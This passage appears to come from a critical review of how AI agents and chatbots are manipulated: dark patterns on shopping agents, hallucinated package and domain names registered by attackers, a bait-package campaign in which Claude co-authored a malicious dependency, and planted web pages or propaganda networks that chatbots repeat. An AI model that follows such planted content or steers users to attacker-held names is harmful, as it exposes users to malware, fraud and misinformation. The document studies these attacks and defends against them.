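Several of the experiments suggest that newer and stronger models resist these attacks better. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models more often choose the better product when the choice is clear, and in Bansal and colleagues' market some of the strongest models ignored most of the lies. With misleading charts, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 40% of the tasks that it could otherwise do, compared with 48% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's rate fell from 59% for GPT-5.5 to 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model's skill at the ordinary task is a poor guide to its resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 each solved 45% of the tasks with misleading charts, although Haiku had solved 61% with sound charts and Opus 87%, a drop of 16 points for Haiku and 42 for Opus.

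Cuvin and colleagues found, by contrast, that dark patterns can work better on larger models and on models given more room to reason. Among four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, the largest took the unwanted action in 73.7% of attempts, against 38.5% for the smallest. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason raised its rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made no difference to the rate for OpenAI's o3.

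These increases may partly reflect how far each agent got. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks and took the unwanted action in 38.5%, so it did neither in at least 49.8% of its attempts. Gemini, with its smallest reasoning budget, did neither in at least 46%. An agent that gets stuck on an early page never reaches a dark pattern at the checkout, so it avoids the unwanted action without having resisted anything. A fairer comparison would count only the attempts in which the agent reached the dark pattern.

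Even so, reasoning can do harm. In one of the air fryer tasks, a pop-up urged the visitor to buy a particular air fryer before it disappeared. With little room to reason, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With more room, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised air fryer.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They sent 3,600 agents, running on six models, through a simulated grocery shop. Some saw a preselected product, some saw a cue about what other people choose, and a control group saw neither. Both kinds of influence worked, but with more reasoning, agents followed the preselected option less and the social cue more. A preselected option works mainly on agents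 that overlook it, so more reasoning should reduce its influence. More reasoning can have the opposite effect with a claim about popularity, which works on agents that read it and take it into account. The social cue's influence increased mainly in each company's smaller model, so larger models may be better at discounting such claims once they have read them.

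## Field tests and real attacks that used names models suggest

In early 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso Security, tested whether people would install a package that models had made up. Lanyado had asked four models programming questions and noticed a nonexistent Python package, huggingface-cli, in their answers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does have a command-line tool, but it installs as part of a package called huggingface_hub. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Several large companies used or recommended the package in their public code, and the instructions for an Alibaba research project included installing it.

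Many downloads from a registry are automated, because security companies scan new packages and mirror sites copy them. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name that only automated systems would be expected to download. The post calls the 30,000 downloads authentic, but doesn't give the nonsense package's total or explain how Lanyado adjusted for those downloads. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 on its page *Bar Lanyado*.

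Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, searched GitHub for commands that download and run an npm package in one step, and checked whether the packages existed. One missing package was react-codeshift, whose name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a single change in October 2025, when somebody added 47 machine-written skills to a public collection. At least two of the skills contained the name. Other people then copied the collection. One user pasted the skill into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, it had spread to 237 repositories.

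In this case a model had to invent the name only once. After that the name was part of the surroundings, and any assistant that loaded the skill could repeat it by trusting the skill's instructions. An attacker who took over such a name would depend more on how many people copy the skill file than on how often models invent the name.

Eriksen's package had about 74 downloads on the first day, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. He says such packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none afterwards. He concludes that the later downloads came from AI agents following the skills.

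### What a download count can prove

Both tests show that a stranger could take the name, and that computers then fetched the package. The counts don't show who asked for it or why. The 12 later downloads Eriksen recorded could have come from agents, from people who read the skill and typed the command, or from a scanner that came back. He inferred from the download pattern that agents were responsible, but did not observe one running the command. The pattern differs from his baseline, but 12 downloads are very few to base a conclusion on.

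Lanyado's total is too large to be a few stray downloads, but it may include several kinds of installation. A company server that rebuilds a program every hour may download its packages again each time, so a single mistaken line in one project could produce more than 2,000 downloads in three months. Once the name was in Alibaba's instructions, readers could copy it without asking a model. Some programmers may also have guessed it, since the real tool has a similar name. The nonsense package doesn't control for any of this, because nobody would guess its name or copy it into a project.

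There is good evidence that models produced both names before anyone registered them, but it is unknown how many of the installations resulted from a model's answer. A saved conversation or an agent's log could link an installation to an answer, but neither test has one. An experimenter could also register a set of equally plausible names, only half of which models suggest, and compare downloads between the two halves.

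### Malicious packages with plausible names

Researchers can usually analyze the package used in a real attack and describe what it does. Often the only evidence that a model's error played a part is that the package's name looks like one a model would suggest.

One widely cited example is unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name shortens that of a genuine one, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Durnas's article for Aikido, *What is Slopsquatting?*, reports that the malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests that models may still recommend it, other software may list it as a dependency, or people may find it in outdated documentation and forum posts. Durnas calls it only potentially an intentional case of slopsquatting, and says Aikido cannot prove what attackers intend with such names.

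The package belonged to a campaign that Koi Security discovered in October 2025 and named PhantomRaven. The campaign consisted of 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The packages' own code only printed a greeting, but installing them made npm fetch another package from the attacker's server, and that package collected information about the victim's computer.

Koi Security states as fact that the attacker chose the names to exploit hallucinations. It gives three examples that an assistant "might" suggest, but shows no model output containing any of them. It also says that some victims installed the packages because an AI recommended them. As evidence, it mentions that other projects listed the packages as dependencies, but it doesn't identify those projects or show how the names got into them.

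Other researchers explain the names differently. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to the list and described the campaign as imitating brands such as Adobe and Airbnb, without mentioning model errors. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more. They use the term slopsquatting, but say the attacker chose one group of names expecting developers to leave out a prefix. A developer who did this would type unused-imports instead of eslint-plugin-unused-imports.

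Part of the campaign also resembles dependency confusion, a technique that Birsan published in 2021 and that doesn't require a model. Some of the names that Misal and Raj list imitate a company's private packages, and Sonatype found a package with the version number 99.0.0, which is very high, like those Birsan used.

Even the malicious intent is disputed. In March 2026 the packages' author told Misal and Raj that the aim was to show companies they were vulnerable, possibly to claim rewards for reporting the flaw. The packages do not appear to have stolen any passwords or other secrets, although Koi Security had reported that they were doing so. Misal and Raj still object to the methods, because the author used more than 50 disposable accounts, collected more information than a test would need, and never told the people affected that it was an experiment.

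Some of the 86,000 downloads may also have been automated, although Sonatype refers to more than 86,000 "potential victims". If machines download each new package 60 to 100 times on its first day, as Eriksen found, those downloads account for roughly 7,600 to 12,600 of the total. Some of the rest may be real installations, and some may be machines fetching later versions.

The evidence that a model was involved is weaker still for WEL1DROPPER, an August 2026 campaign. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes more than 700 packages that one attacker published on npm within 48 hours. The researchers now track 788. The one they examine in detail posed as a toolkit for mobile payments. Developers who followed its documentation would load it into their programs, which was enough to start downloading further malware. Blocking packages from running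 scripts during installation, a common precaution, would not have helped.

Despite the title, the researchers say only that the names appear to come from slopsquatting or from a random generator. The Hacker News (2026) quotes one of them, Paul McCarty, saying the same. Gridinsoft's *NUL1DROPPER npm Malware Runs When a Package Is Imported*, which uses another name for the same malware, adds that the word "Russian" is also based on circumstantial clues. None of the three sources reports asking a model programming questions to see whether it would suggest any of the 788 names.

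The attacker may well have used a model to write the names, but that would not mean that models suggest them to programmers. Anyone can ask a chatbot for hundreds of plausible package names, and a victim's chatbot may never produce any of them.

### Packages written for models to choose

PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs reported in April 2026, is the nearest thing to a documented case of a model bringing malware into a real project. It didn't depend on invented names. The attackers published packages for cryptocurrency programmers that had some real functions and documentation full of praise. These packages contained no malware themselves but listed malicious packages as dependencies, so anyone who installed them also got the malware.

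Separating the bait from the malicious packages made the campaign hard to stop. When npm removed one of these packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and soon changed the bait to install it. The bait stayed online and kept whatever reputation it had built up. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, counts 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

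On 28 February 2026, a change to an automated crypto-trading program called openpaw-graveyard added one of the bait packages. The project's records name Claude Opus as co-author of the change. The malware looked for files where developers keep keys and passwords and sent them to the attackers, which could give them access to users' crypto wallets. Pezo found an earlier mention of the same package on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work. A bot had written there in January that the package had a function it needed.

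The co-author line shows that the model helped write the change, but not that it chose the package. The programmer may have asked for the package by name, and Pezo doesn't have the conversation. The bot's post is better evidence of a choice because it gives a reason, although models can be wrong about why they did something. Pezo doesn't report that anyone lost money in either case.

Pezo infers from the number of packages and their boastful documentation that AI agents may have been the real targets. The report also says that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but two examples can't support that comparison. A change that a person makes alone has no co-author line, so it would be harder to recognise as a person's mistake. Persuasive documentation also works on people.

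Attackers do gain one advantage when the reader is a model rather than a particular programmer. As Pezo points out, they can test a lure before using it. They can take a typical project to the model their victims use, ask for help, see whether it recommends their package, and rewrite the documentation until it does.

### Official-looking names on ClawHub

Researchers have found squatting on ClawHub, the marketplace for assistants' add-ons, but it used official-looking names rather than ones that models invent. The security company Manifold Security found 23 plugins (add-ons that run code) under the prefixes @openclaw and @clawhub. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* says they belonged to accounts with no connection to either organisation. The catalogue then held 1,508 plugins, 557 of them with an owner's prefix.

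Like npm, ClawHub was supposed to reserve each organisation's prefix for its owner, but it did not enforce the rule consistently. HEAL Security reports that the 23 plugins belonged to 15 accounts. It also reports that by 19 June 2026 ClawHub had removed all 23 from its public list and introduced a dispute procedure. OpenClaw's documentation describes how an organisation can use this procedure to ask staff to reserve, transfer or hide a name.

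A false prefix could mislead a person as easily as a model. In a video for Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, explains why such a prefix is risky even when the code behind it isn't malicious. None of these accounts describes an attack through the 23 plugins or a model choosing one because of its name.

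Attackers have also published openly malicious skills on ClawHub. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that at least 14 were uploaded between 27 and 29 January 2026, posing as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing wallets. That disguise works on anyone who wants such a tool. Neither case involves the wrong identifiers that assistants chose in the tests by Spira and colleagues, so no reported attack yet matches those tests.

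### Phishing domains that models produced first

Unit 42 has dated records of what its models produced, which the reports on malicious packages lack. Its researchers collected the domains that two models invented, then watched for anyone registering them. On 8 March 2026, the models produced 13 addresses on a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, 23 days later, somebody registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace to collect payment details.

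In another case, the models produced the domain on 18 February, and 51 days later, on 10 April, somebody registered it and began offering a malicious Android app in a postal service's name. Two domains that imitated betting companies were registered after 40 and 45 days, and one that resembled a European bank's after 35. The post's summary gives the shortest gap as 18 days, but none of the cases it describes is shorter than 23.

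The same person registered both betting domains within 18 minutes of each other, so the five cases are not all independent. The bank domain had a previous owner, and whoever took it over may have chosen it for its history. Unit 42 reports only the new registration of that domain and does not describe an attack, so the case is not evidence of a successful one.

The more serious problem is the size of the watch list, which held about 250,000 domains. Unit 42 does not say how many of them were registered, or how many of those registrations were harmless. Criminals often combine a brand with a word such as "login" or "business", so a list this long would include some of their domains by coincidence. A second list of equally plausible domains that the models had not produced would show how many matches to expect by chance.

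### Two routes to the same name

The main objection to all these cases is that attackers and models may arrive at the same plausible name independently. Unit 42's sixth case supports this objection. On 1 April 2025 an attacker registered a domain that combined the name of a large bank in the United Arab Emirates with the word "business", and used it to steal login details from companies. The models produced the same domain 11 months later. Unit 42 takes this as proof that models invent names predictably. The attacker could have got the name from an older model, but it is also an obvious choice for anyone imitating a bank's site for business customers.

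One of the models may also have learned the domain from its training data. Unit 42 rules this out, saying that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains. That is true of the five later cases but may not be true of this one, since the models date from April and June 2025. Their training data probably ended earlier, but the post doesn't say when.

The fake marketplace doesn't settle the question either. Unit 42 found that the attacker had built the site with a coding assistant, and concludes that models' tendency to invent the domain led both sides to it. In the session logs it describes, the attacker used the assistant to copy the real shop and write the software that collected the victims' data, but Unit 42 does not report that the assistant suggested the domain.

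References to missing packages can also arise without a model. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recounts that he began his search in July 2025 after finding an instruction in a programming library's documentation to run an npm package that did not exist. An attacker can find such gaps by reading documentation, without querying a model.

The objection weakens the claim that attackers study models' errors, but the danger to users is much the same. A phishing site can harm someone a chatbot sends there even if the attacker chose the address without thinking of chatbots. If models and attackers follow the same naming habits, attackers will sometimes happen to own a name that models suggest. Defenders may also be able to use lists of names that models invent to predict which names attackers are likely to register, whatever the attackers' reasons.

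### Whether a model sent anyone there

A report could show that a model suggested the name, that the attacker was relying on the model to suggest it, and that the suggestion led a victim there. The table gives the evidence on each point.

| Case | A model suggested it | The attacker counted on that | A model led a victim there |
|---|---|---|---|
| unused-imports | No model output published | Koi Security asserts it; Durnas says it can't be proved | Koi Security asserts it but names no victim |
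| WEL1DROPPER | No test reported | Unknown | No case reported |
| PromptMink | Probably, in one project and one bot's post | Likely, judging by the documentation | One project, but no record of who chose the package |
| ClawHub prefixes | No test reported | No evidence | No case reported |
| Unit 42's domains | Yes, before five of the six registrations | Unknown | No case reported |

PromptMink is the only case with an identifiable project, and the error there was misplaced trust. None of these reports documents a victim whom a model sent to an attacker by inventing a name.

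Such victims would be hard to find. A programmer who installs a malicious package may never notice, or may no longer have the conversation that led to it. Registries record downloads and website owners can see visits, but neither normally has access to the chat. However, most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against malicious packages or websites, and a documented victim would help their case. More than two and a half years after Lanyado's test, they have not produced one, which is some evidence that successful attacks of this kind are still uncommon, though it doesn't rule them out.

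### How many invented names somebody registers

An accident let Churilov measure whether publishing invented package names helps attackers, instead of relying on single cases. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the security firm Socket the names that all five tested models had invented. The next day, Churilov published the list by mistake along with the study's code, and the list stayed online until 7 November. If publication helps attackers, people should have registered these names more often than the other invented names, which had never been public. Churilov decided how to compare the two groups before checking the registries.

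By 7 November somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. One was among the 104 names on the corrected list. The other 24 were among the 2,178 unpublished names, and their median wait before registration was 89 days. One of the 25 packages carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so they could be malware, ordinary software or reservations by other researchers.

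Attackers evidently did not register these names in bulk, since about 99% remained unclaimed for six months. That is surprising, even allowing for names that the registries block, because the names are easy to find and free to register.

The count also makes it less likely that WEL1DROPPER, whose packages appeared during the same period, was connected to names that models invent. Only three of the 25 registered names were on npm, so unless npm erased other packages without a trace, hardly any of the campaign's 788 names can have been among the 536 npm names that Churilov's five models invented. A connection is still possible, because a model that gets many questions about mobile payments might invent different names.

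To measure the effect of publication, Churilov compared names on the list with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching them by length and by how often they came up. None of 87 names on the list had been registered, compared with 2 of 101 in the comparison group. The difference is −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5), which gives no sign that publication led to more registrations.

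But the study could easily have missed an effect. With groups of this size, if 1% of names normally get registered, publication would have had to raise the share to about 10.5% to give the study an 80% chance of detecting it. The result itself narrows the possibilities somewhat. If each listed name had a 3% chance of being taken, independently of the others, the probability of finding none among 87 would be

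0.97<sup>87</sup> ≈ 0.07.

The data are therefore still compatible with three times the usual rate. At 5%, the same calculation gives about 0.01, so a fivefold increase looks unlikely.

However, the 87 names leave out the one listed name that somebody registered, because no name in the comparison group was similar enough to match it. Comparing all 104 listed names with all 2,178 others gives an interval that extends to +4.2 percentage points. An increase that large would make the rate nearly five times the usual one. Churilov's abstract says the data exclude increases above 2.5 points, but this is true only of the comparison using the 87 names.

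Few people seem to have seen the list. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider made a public copy of the project. Thirteen of the names were easier to find because Churilov had printed them in earlier versions of the paper. Somebody registered one of these, and nobody registered any of the other 91. With only one registration, this could well be chance (p = 0.13), but the study is little evidence that publicising such a list widely would be safe.

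The study also can't show whether a model's suggestion makes a name attractive to attackers, because it compares invented names only with one another. Testing this would require a third group of plausible names that no model had suggested. If people registered about 1% of those as well, the 25 registrations would probably have nothing to do with models.

Churilov also found that models suggested the names of at least 23 malicious packages that the registries had already removed. The attackers may have picked these names because older models invented them, or because people were making the same mistake. The models may even have learned some of the names from warnings about the malware. npm now holds 13 of the names with placeholders, so a new attacker can't simply take them over. The other ten are from PyPI, and Churilov doesn't say whether anyone could register them again.

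## Planted web content in chatbot answers

The effect of false web pages on a chatbot's answers is easier to trace than a model's effect on package downloads. A chatbot that searches the web often links to the pages it used, and anyone can ask it the same question again, but a download count can't show whether a model sent anyone to the package.

A false claim on a web page can get into a chatbot's answers through live search or training data. Live search is much faster, because the model can repeat the claim as soon as a search returns the page, sometimes within a day of publication. The model usually stops repeating the claim once the page goes offline or better pages outrank it.

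Planted content takes longer to affect a chatbot's answers through training than through search. Developers copy enormous numbers of web pages, filter them, and train their next model to predict the text. If many of the pages make the same false claim, the model may later state it from memory, without searching. Months can pass before the developer releases the model, and one page among billions will rarely matter. But the claim can persist for as long as people use the model, even if the original pages are deleted, and the answer may contain no link that shows where it came from.

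### The hot dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website about the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of what followed. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added "this is not satire" to the page, the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

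The chatbots must have found the page by searching. Despite the title of Schneier's post, training data can hardly explain their answers, because no company trains and releases a new model overnight.

Germain also published a page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host typed the subject into Google, and the AI Overview named two of the invented officers. But when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the hot dog title with an article about a later contest in Paris, the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. If so, publicity about a hoax can help keep it in chatbot answers, though it can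 also correct them. A reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok that called Germain's page deliberately fake and described the coverage.

The test shows that planting a claim can take little time or money, but not how often it works. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic show a flat line. Germain's page was easy to find because it had no competition, but hardly anyone would have asked the question if he hadn't written about it. An attacker needs a subject that people ask about and that few reliable pages cover. The test also doesn't show why the attack failed on Claude, which may have recognised the joke or may not have received the page in its search results. Neither this test nor Shah and Ozgur's laboratory test, in which they put their false article at the top of the search results themselves,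 shows how hard it is to reach that position on a subject that reputable sources cover well.

A false claim about a well-known subject can sometimes get into chatbot answers if the claim itself is obscure. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that plants false stories for AI systems got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Much has been written about Trump, but probably very little that denies he had rabies.

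### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles that year. Few people read them; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

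NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that this was working. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, asking about each claim in three ways. The "innocent" version was a neutral question, the "leading" one assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" one was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

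A month later, on 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, a much lower figure than the previous month's. Another measure, links to Pravda sites, appeared in 34 answers (8%), usually while the chatbot cast doubt on the claim.

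Different scoring methods explain part of the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. This criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard scored an answer as a refutation if the answer classified the claim as misinformation.

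How NewsGuard worded its prompts probably matters more. Two thirds of them either assumed the claim was true or tried to get the chatbot to produce it, and NewsGuard gives no separate results for the neutral third. A repetition rate of about 50% on the other prompts would give the published 33% even if the neutral ones produced no repetition, so 33% is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. Chatbots did sometimes repeat false claims in response to neutral questions. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim as fact and cited Pravda articles.

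The choice of subjects does not explain the lower rate in the second study. Ten of its 13 questions should have been hard for the chatbots because they concerned narrow claims. Five came from NewsGuard, and five were matched to stories that only Pravda sites carried.

The choice of chatbots may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, including Claude and Perplexity, were not in the second study, and NewsGuard keeps the results for individual chatbots private. Chatbots can differ a great deal. In the second study, Gemini supported a false claim in 14 of its answers (13.5%), while the other three chatbots together did so in 7 of 312 (about 2%).

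NewsGuard's report may also have helped to correct the answers it criticised, since chatbots could now find articles that refuted the claims. When a writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, tried two of NewsGuard's prompts that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, either by spreading them or by not responding. The equivalent figure in the March audit was about 52%, but the two audits may have used different claims, so the comparison is rough.

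### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause of these citations. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to narrow questions, and none were responses to the three questions about claims that reputable media had widely refuted. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its links should have appeared for all kinds of questions. They conclude that chatbots cite these sites because there is little else to find on some topics, a gap known as a data void.

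A link to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot's search returned it, not that the model learned the claim in training. Most of the false answers have no such link. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used Pravda links as support. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 answers repeated a claim and 56 of all 450 linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 repeated a claim without linking to one, though two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In those cases, the chatbot may have found the claim on other sites, learned it in training, or accepted the question's premise. Asking the same model the same questions with search on and off would help to separate these causes, but neither audit reports doing so.

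Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together. Ridl, a site about Russian affairs, argues that the two audits don't contradict each other because propaganda is most effective where reliable information is scarce. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Lawfare, which covers law and security, explains how propagandists can exploit a void by repeating the same specific terms across fringe sites until AI systems pick them up.

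Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. They would expect a campaign that targeted voids to cover more obscure topics. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them.

The evidence of intent is better for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under Western sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 of the firm's internal documents. They describe plans for fake think tanks, news outlets and reference sites resembling Wikipedia, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three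 of the imitation Wikipedias went online before their hosting provider blocked them. The documents do not show that any chatbot repeated the firm's material.

It is still unclear whether such material affects models through training, but it could enter training data through Wikipedia, which developers commonly use to train models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda sites as sources. As a precaution, the *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) team removed the network's domains from its training data and believed it was the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way.

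### Audits from 2026

Newer audits still disagree, with rates that range from under 10% to 71%. The table shows what each one counted.

| Audit | Questions about | Answers | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, in three styles | 450 | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 mostly narrow claims | 416 | Confirms the claim | 5% |
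| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | Supports or amplifies the claim | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | 256 | Repeats the claim, even if flagged | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organisation, and the EU has sanctioned it. About one answer in six supported the claims, 52% refuted them, and the other 31% used them without mentioning where they came from. A stricter audit might count that last group as repeating the claims too, which would bring the total to nearly half of all answers.

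The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by GDI, a group that studies disinformation. GDI deliberately asked about subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media don't cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time and presented it as true 28% of the time, compared with 20% and 48% for Mistral. Overall, Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of its 128 answers and Mistral in about 34%.

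Those figures are still high, and they support the view that chatbots are most vulnerable in data voids. Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, some answers stated the capture as fact, while others attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, added a warning, or reported no evidence for it. An audit that asks each question only once can easily get an unusually good or bad answer.

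*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), the largest study, found a much smaller problem. An automated system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and put them to five leading models. Less than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the share was lower for questions based on news. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. No model did best on every measure. Gemini never cited Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

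Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't push it in one direction. An audit will tend to overstate the problem if it chooses questions on which chatbots are likely to fail, or if it counts answers that contain a warning. GDI's result and theirs can both be right, since GDI looked for questions that chatbots answer badly, while Greene and Shapiro came closer to sampling the full range. Neither study shows how often real users ask the questions that chatbots answer badly.

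Judging the risk fairly also means considering what people would otherwise have read. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots and search engines handled false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots refuted most of the stories and spread them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore protect people from this kind of propaganda, but a summary that appears unasked above the results may mislead them.

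### Best-of lists and fake studies

Companies have more to gain than Germain did from a subject that little has been written about. He told Scientific American about a study, which he did not name, of requests for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post on a company's own website that ranked the company first.

This shows that such lists get into the chatbot's sources, but not that they determine its recommendation or harm customers. A company that puts itself at the top of its own list may still sell a good product. Germain found more worrying examples. AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and answers to some financial questions drew on sponsored content. The model repeated material that could lead to a bad decision, but Germain named nobody who had lost money or become ill as a result.

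A fraudster could use the same method to publish a false customer-support number for a bank or an airline. The chatbot would only have to repeat the number, and the fraudster would then deceive callers over the phone. Like the login pages in Netcraft's test, the false number would exploit people who ask a chatbot how to reach a company they already trust.

Many claims about how easily companies can influence AI answers come from people with something to sell. Marketing firms offer "generative engine optimisation" (GEO), the practice of making a company more visible in AI answers, and security firms offer protection from its abuse. Both benefit if clients believe GEO works. AdNews, for instance, quotes a director at the market research company Kantar who says Reddit has an above-average influence on GEO, but gives no measurement. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill,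 2026) provides somewhat better support, reporting that researchers could influence AI answers by manipulating public web content. That confirms that the method can work, but doesn't show how many companies use it or how much they earn from it.

### When optimisation becomes an attack

Companies have competed for places in search results for decades, and some people see influencing AI answers as more of the same. On this view, a company that praises itself on its own website is advertising, and the chatbot should recognise an advertisement. Gizmodo called Germain's method a modern search engine optimisation trick. Google encourages some optimisation for AI answers. According to Birdeye, a marketing company, Google published a guide to optimising pages for its AI features in the same week of May 2026 that it revised its rules on abuse.

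Google's old definition of spam, as quoted by Search Engine Land, covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The revised definition adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and says it introduces no new rules. The change followed the BBC's investigation, but Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced (Ticong, 2026, *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*). Google and OpenAI had told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google can remove an offending page from its own search results, but its policy doesn't bind other companies' chatbots.

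A more useful test may be whether the content would still work if readers knew the truth about it and who wrote it. The fake medical study would fail this test, and so would Germain's page, although it harmed nobody. A clear product description would pass, even if its author wrote it with chatbots in mind. The PromptMink packages would fail even if their documentation was accurate, because they installed malware.

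Self-serving lists are harder to judge. On the company's own website, readers can see who wrote the ranking and discount it. If a chatbot repeats the ranking without naming the author, they lose that warning, and the answer can mislead them even if the page did not. Links to the source help only if people follow them, and Germain says that AI Overviews have cut the traffic Google sends to other sites by as much as 70% for some kinds of search. He suggests that chatbots' owners could also be liable for such answers. Section 230, a US law, generally protects internet companies from responsibility for what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose own product makes the false statement.

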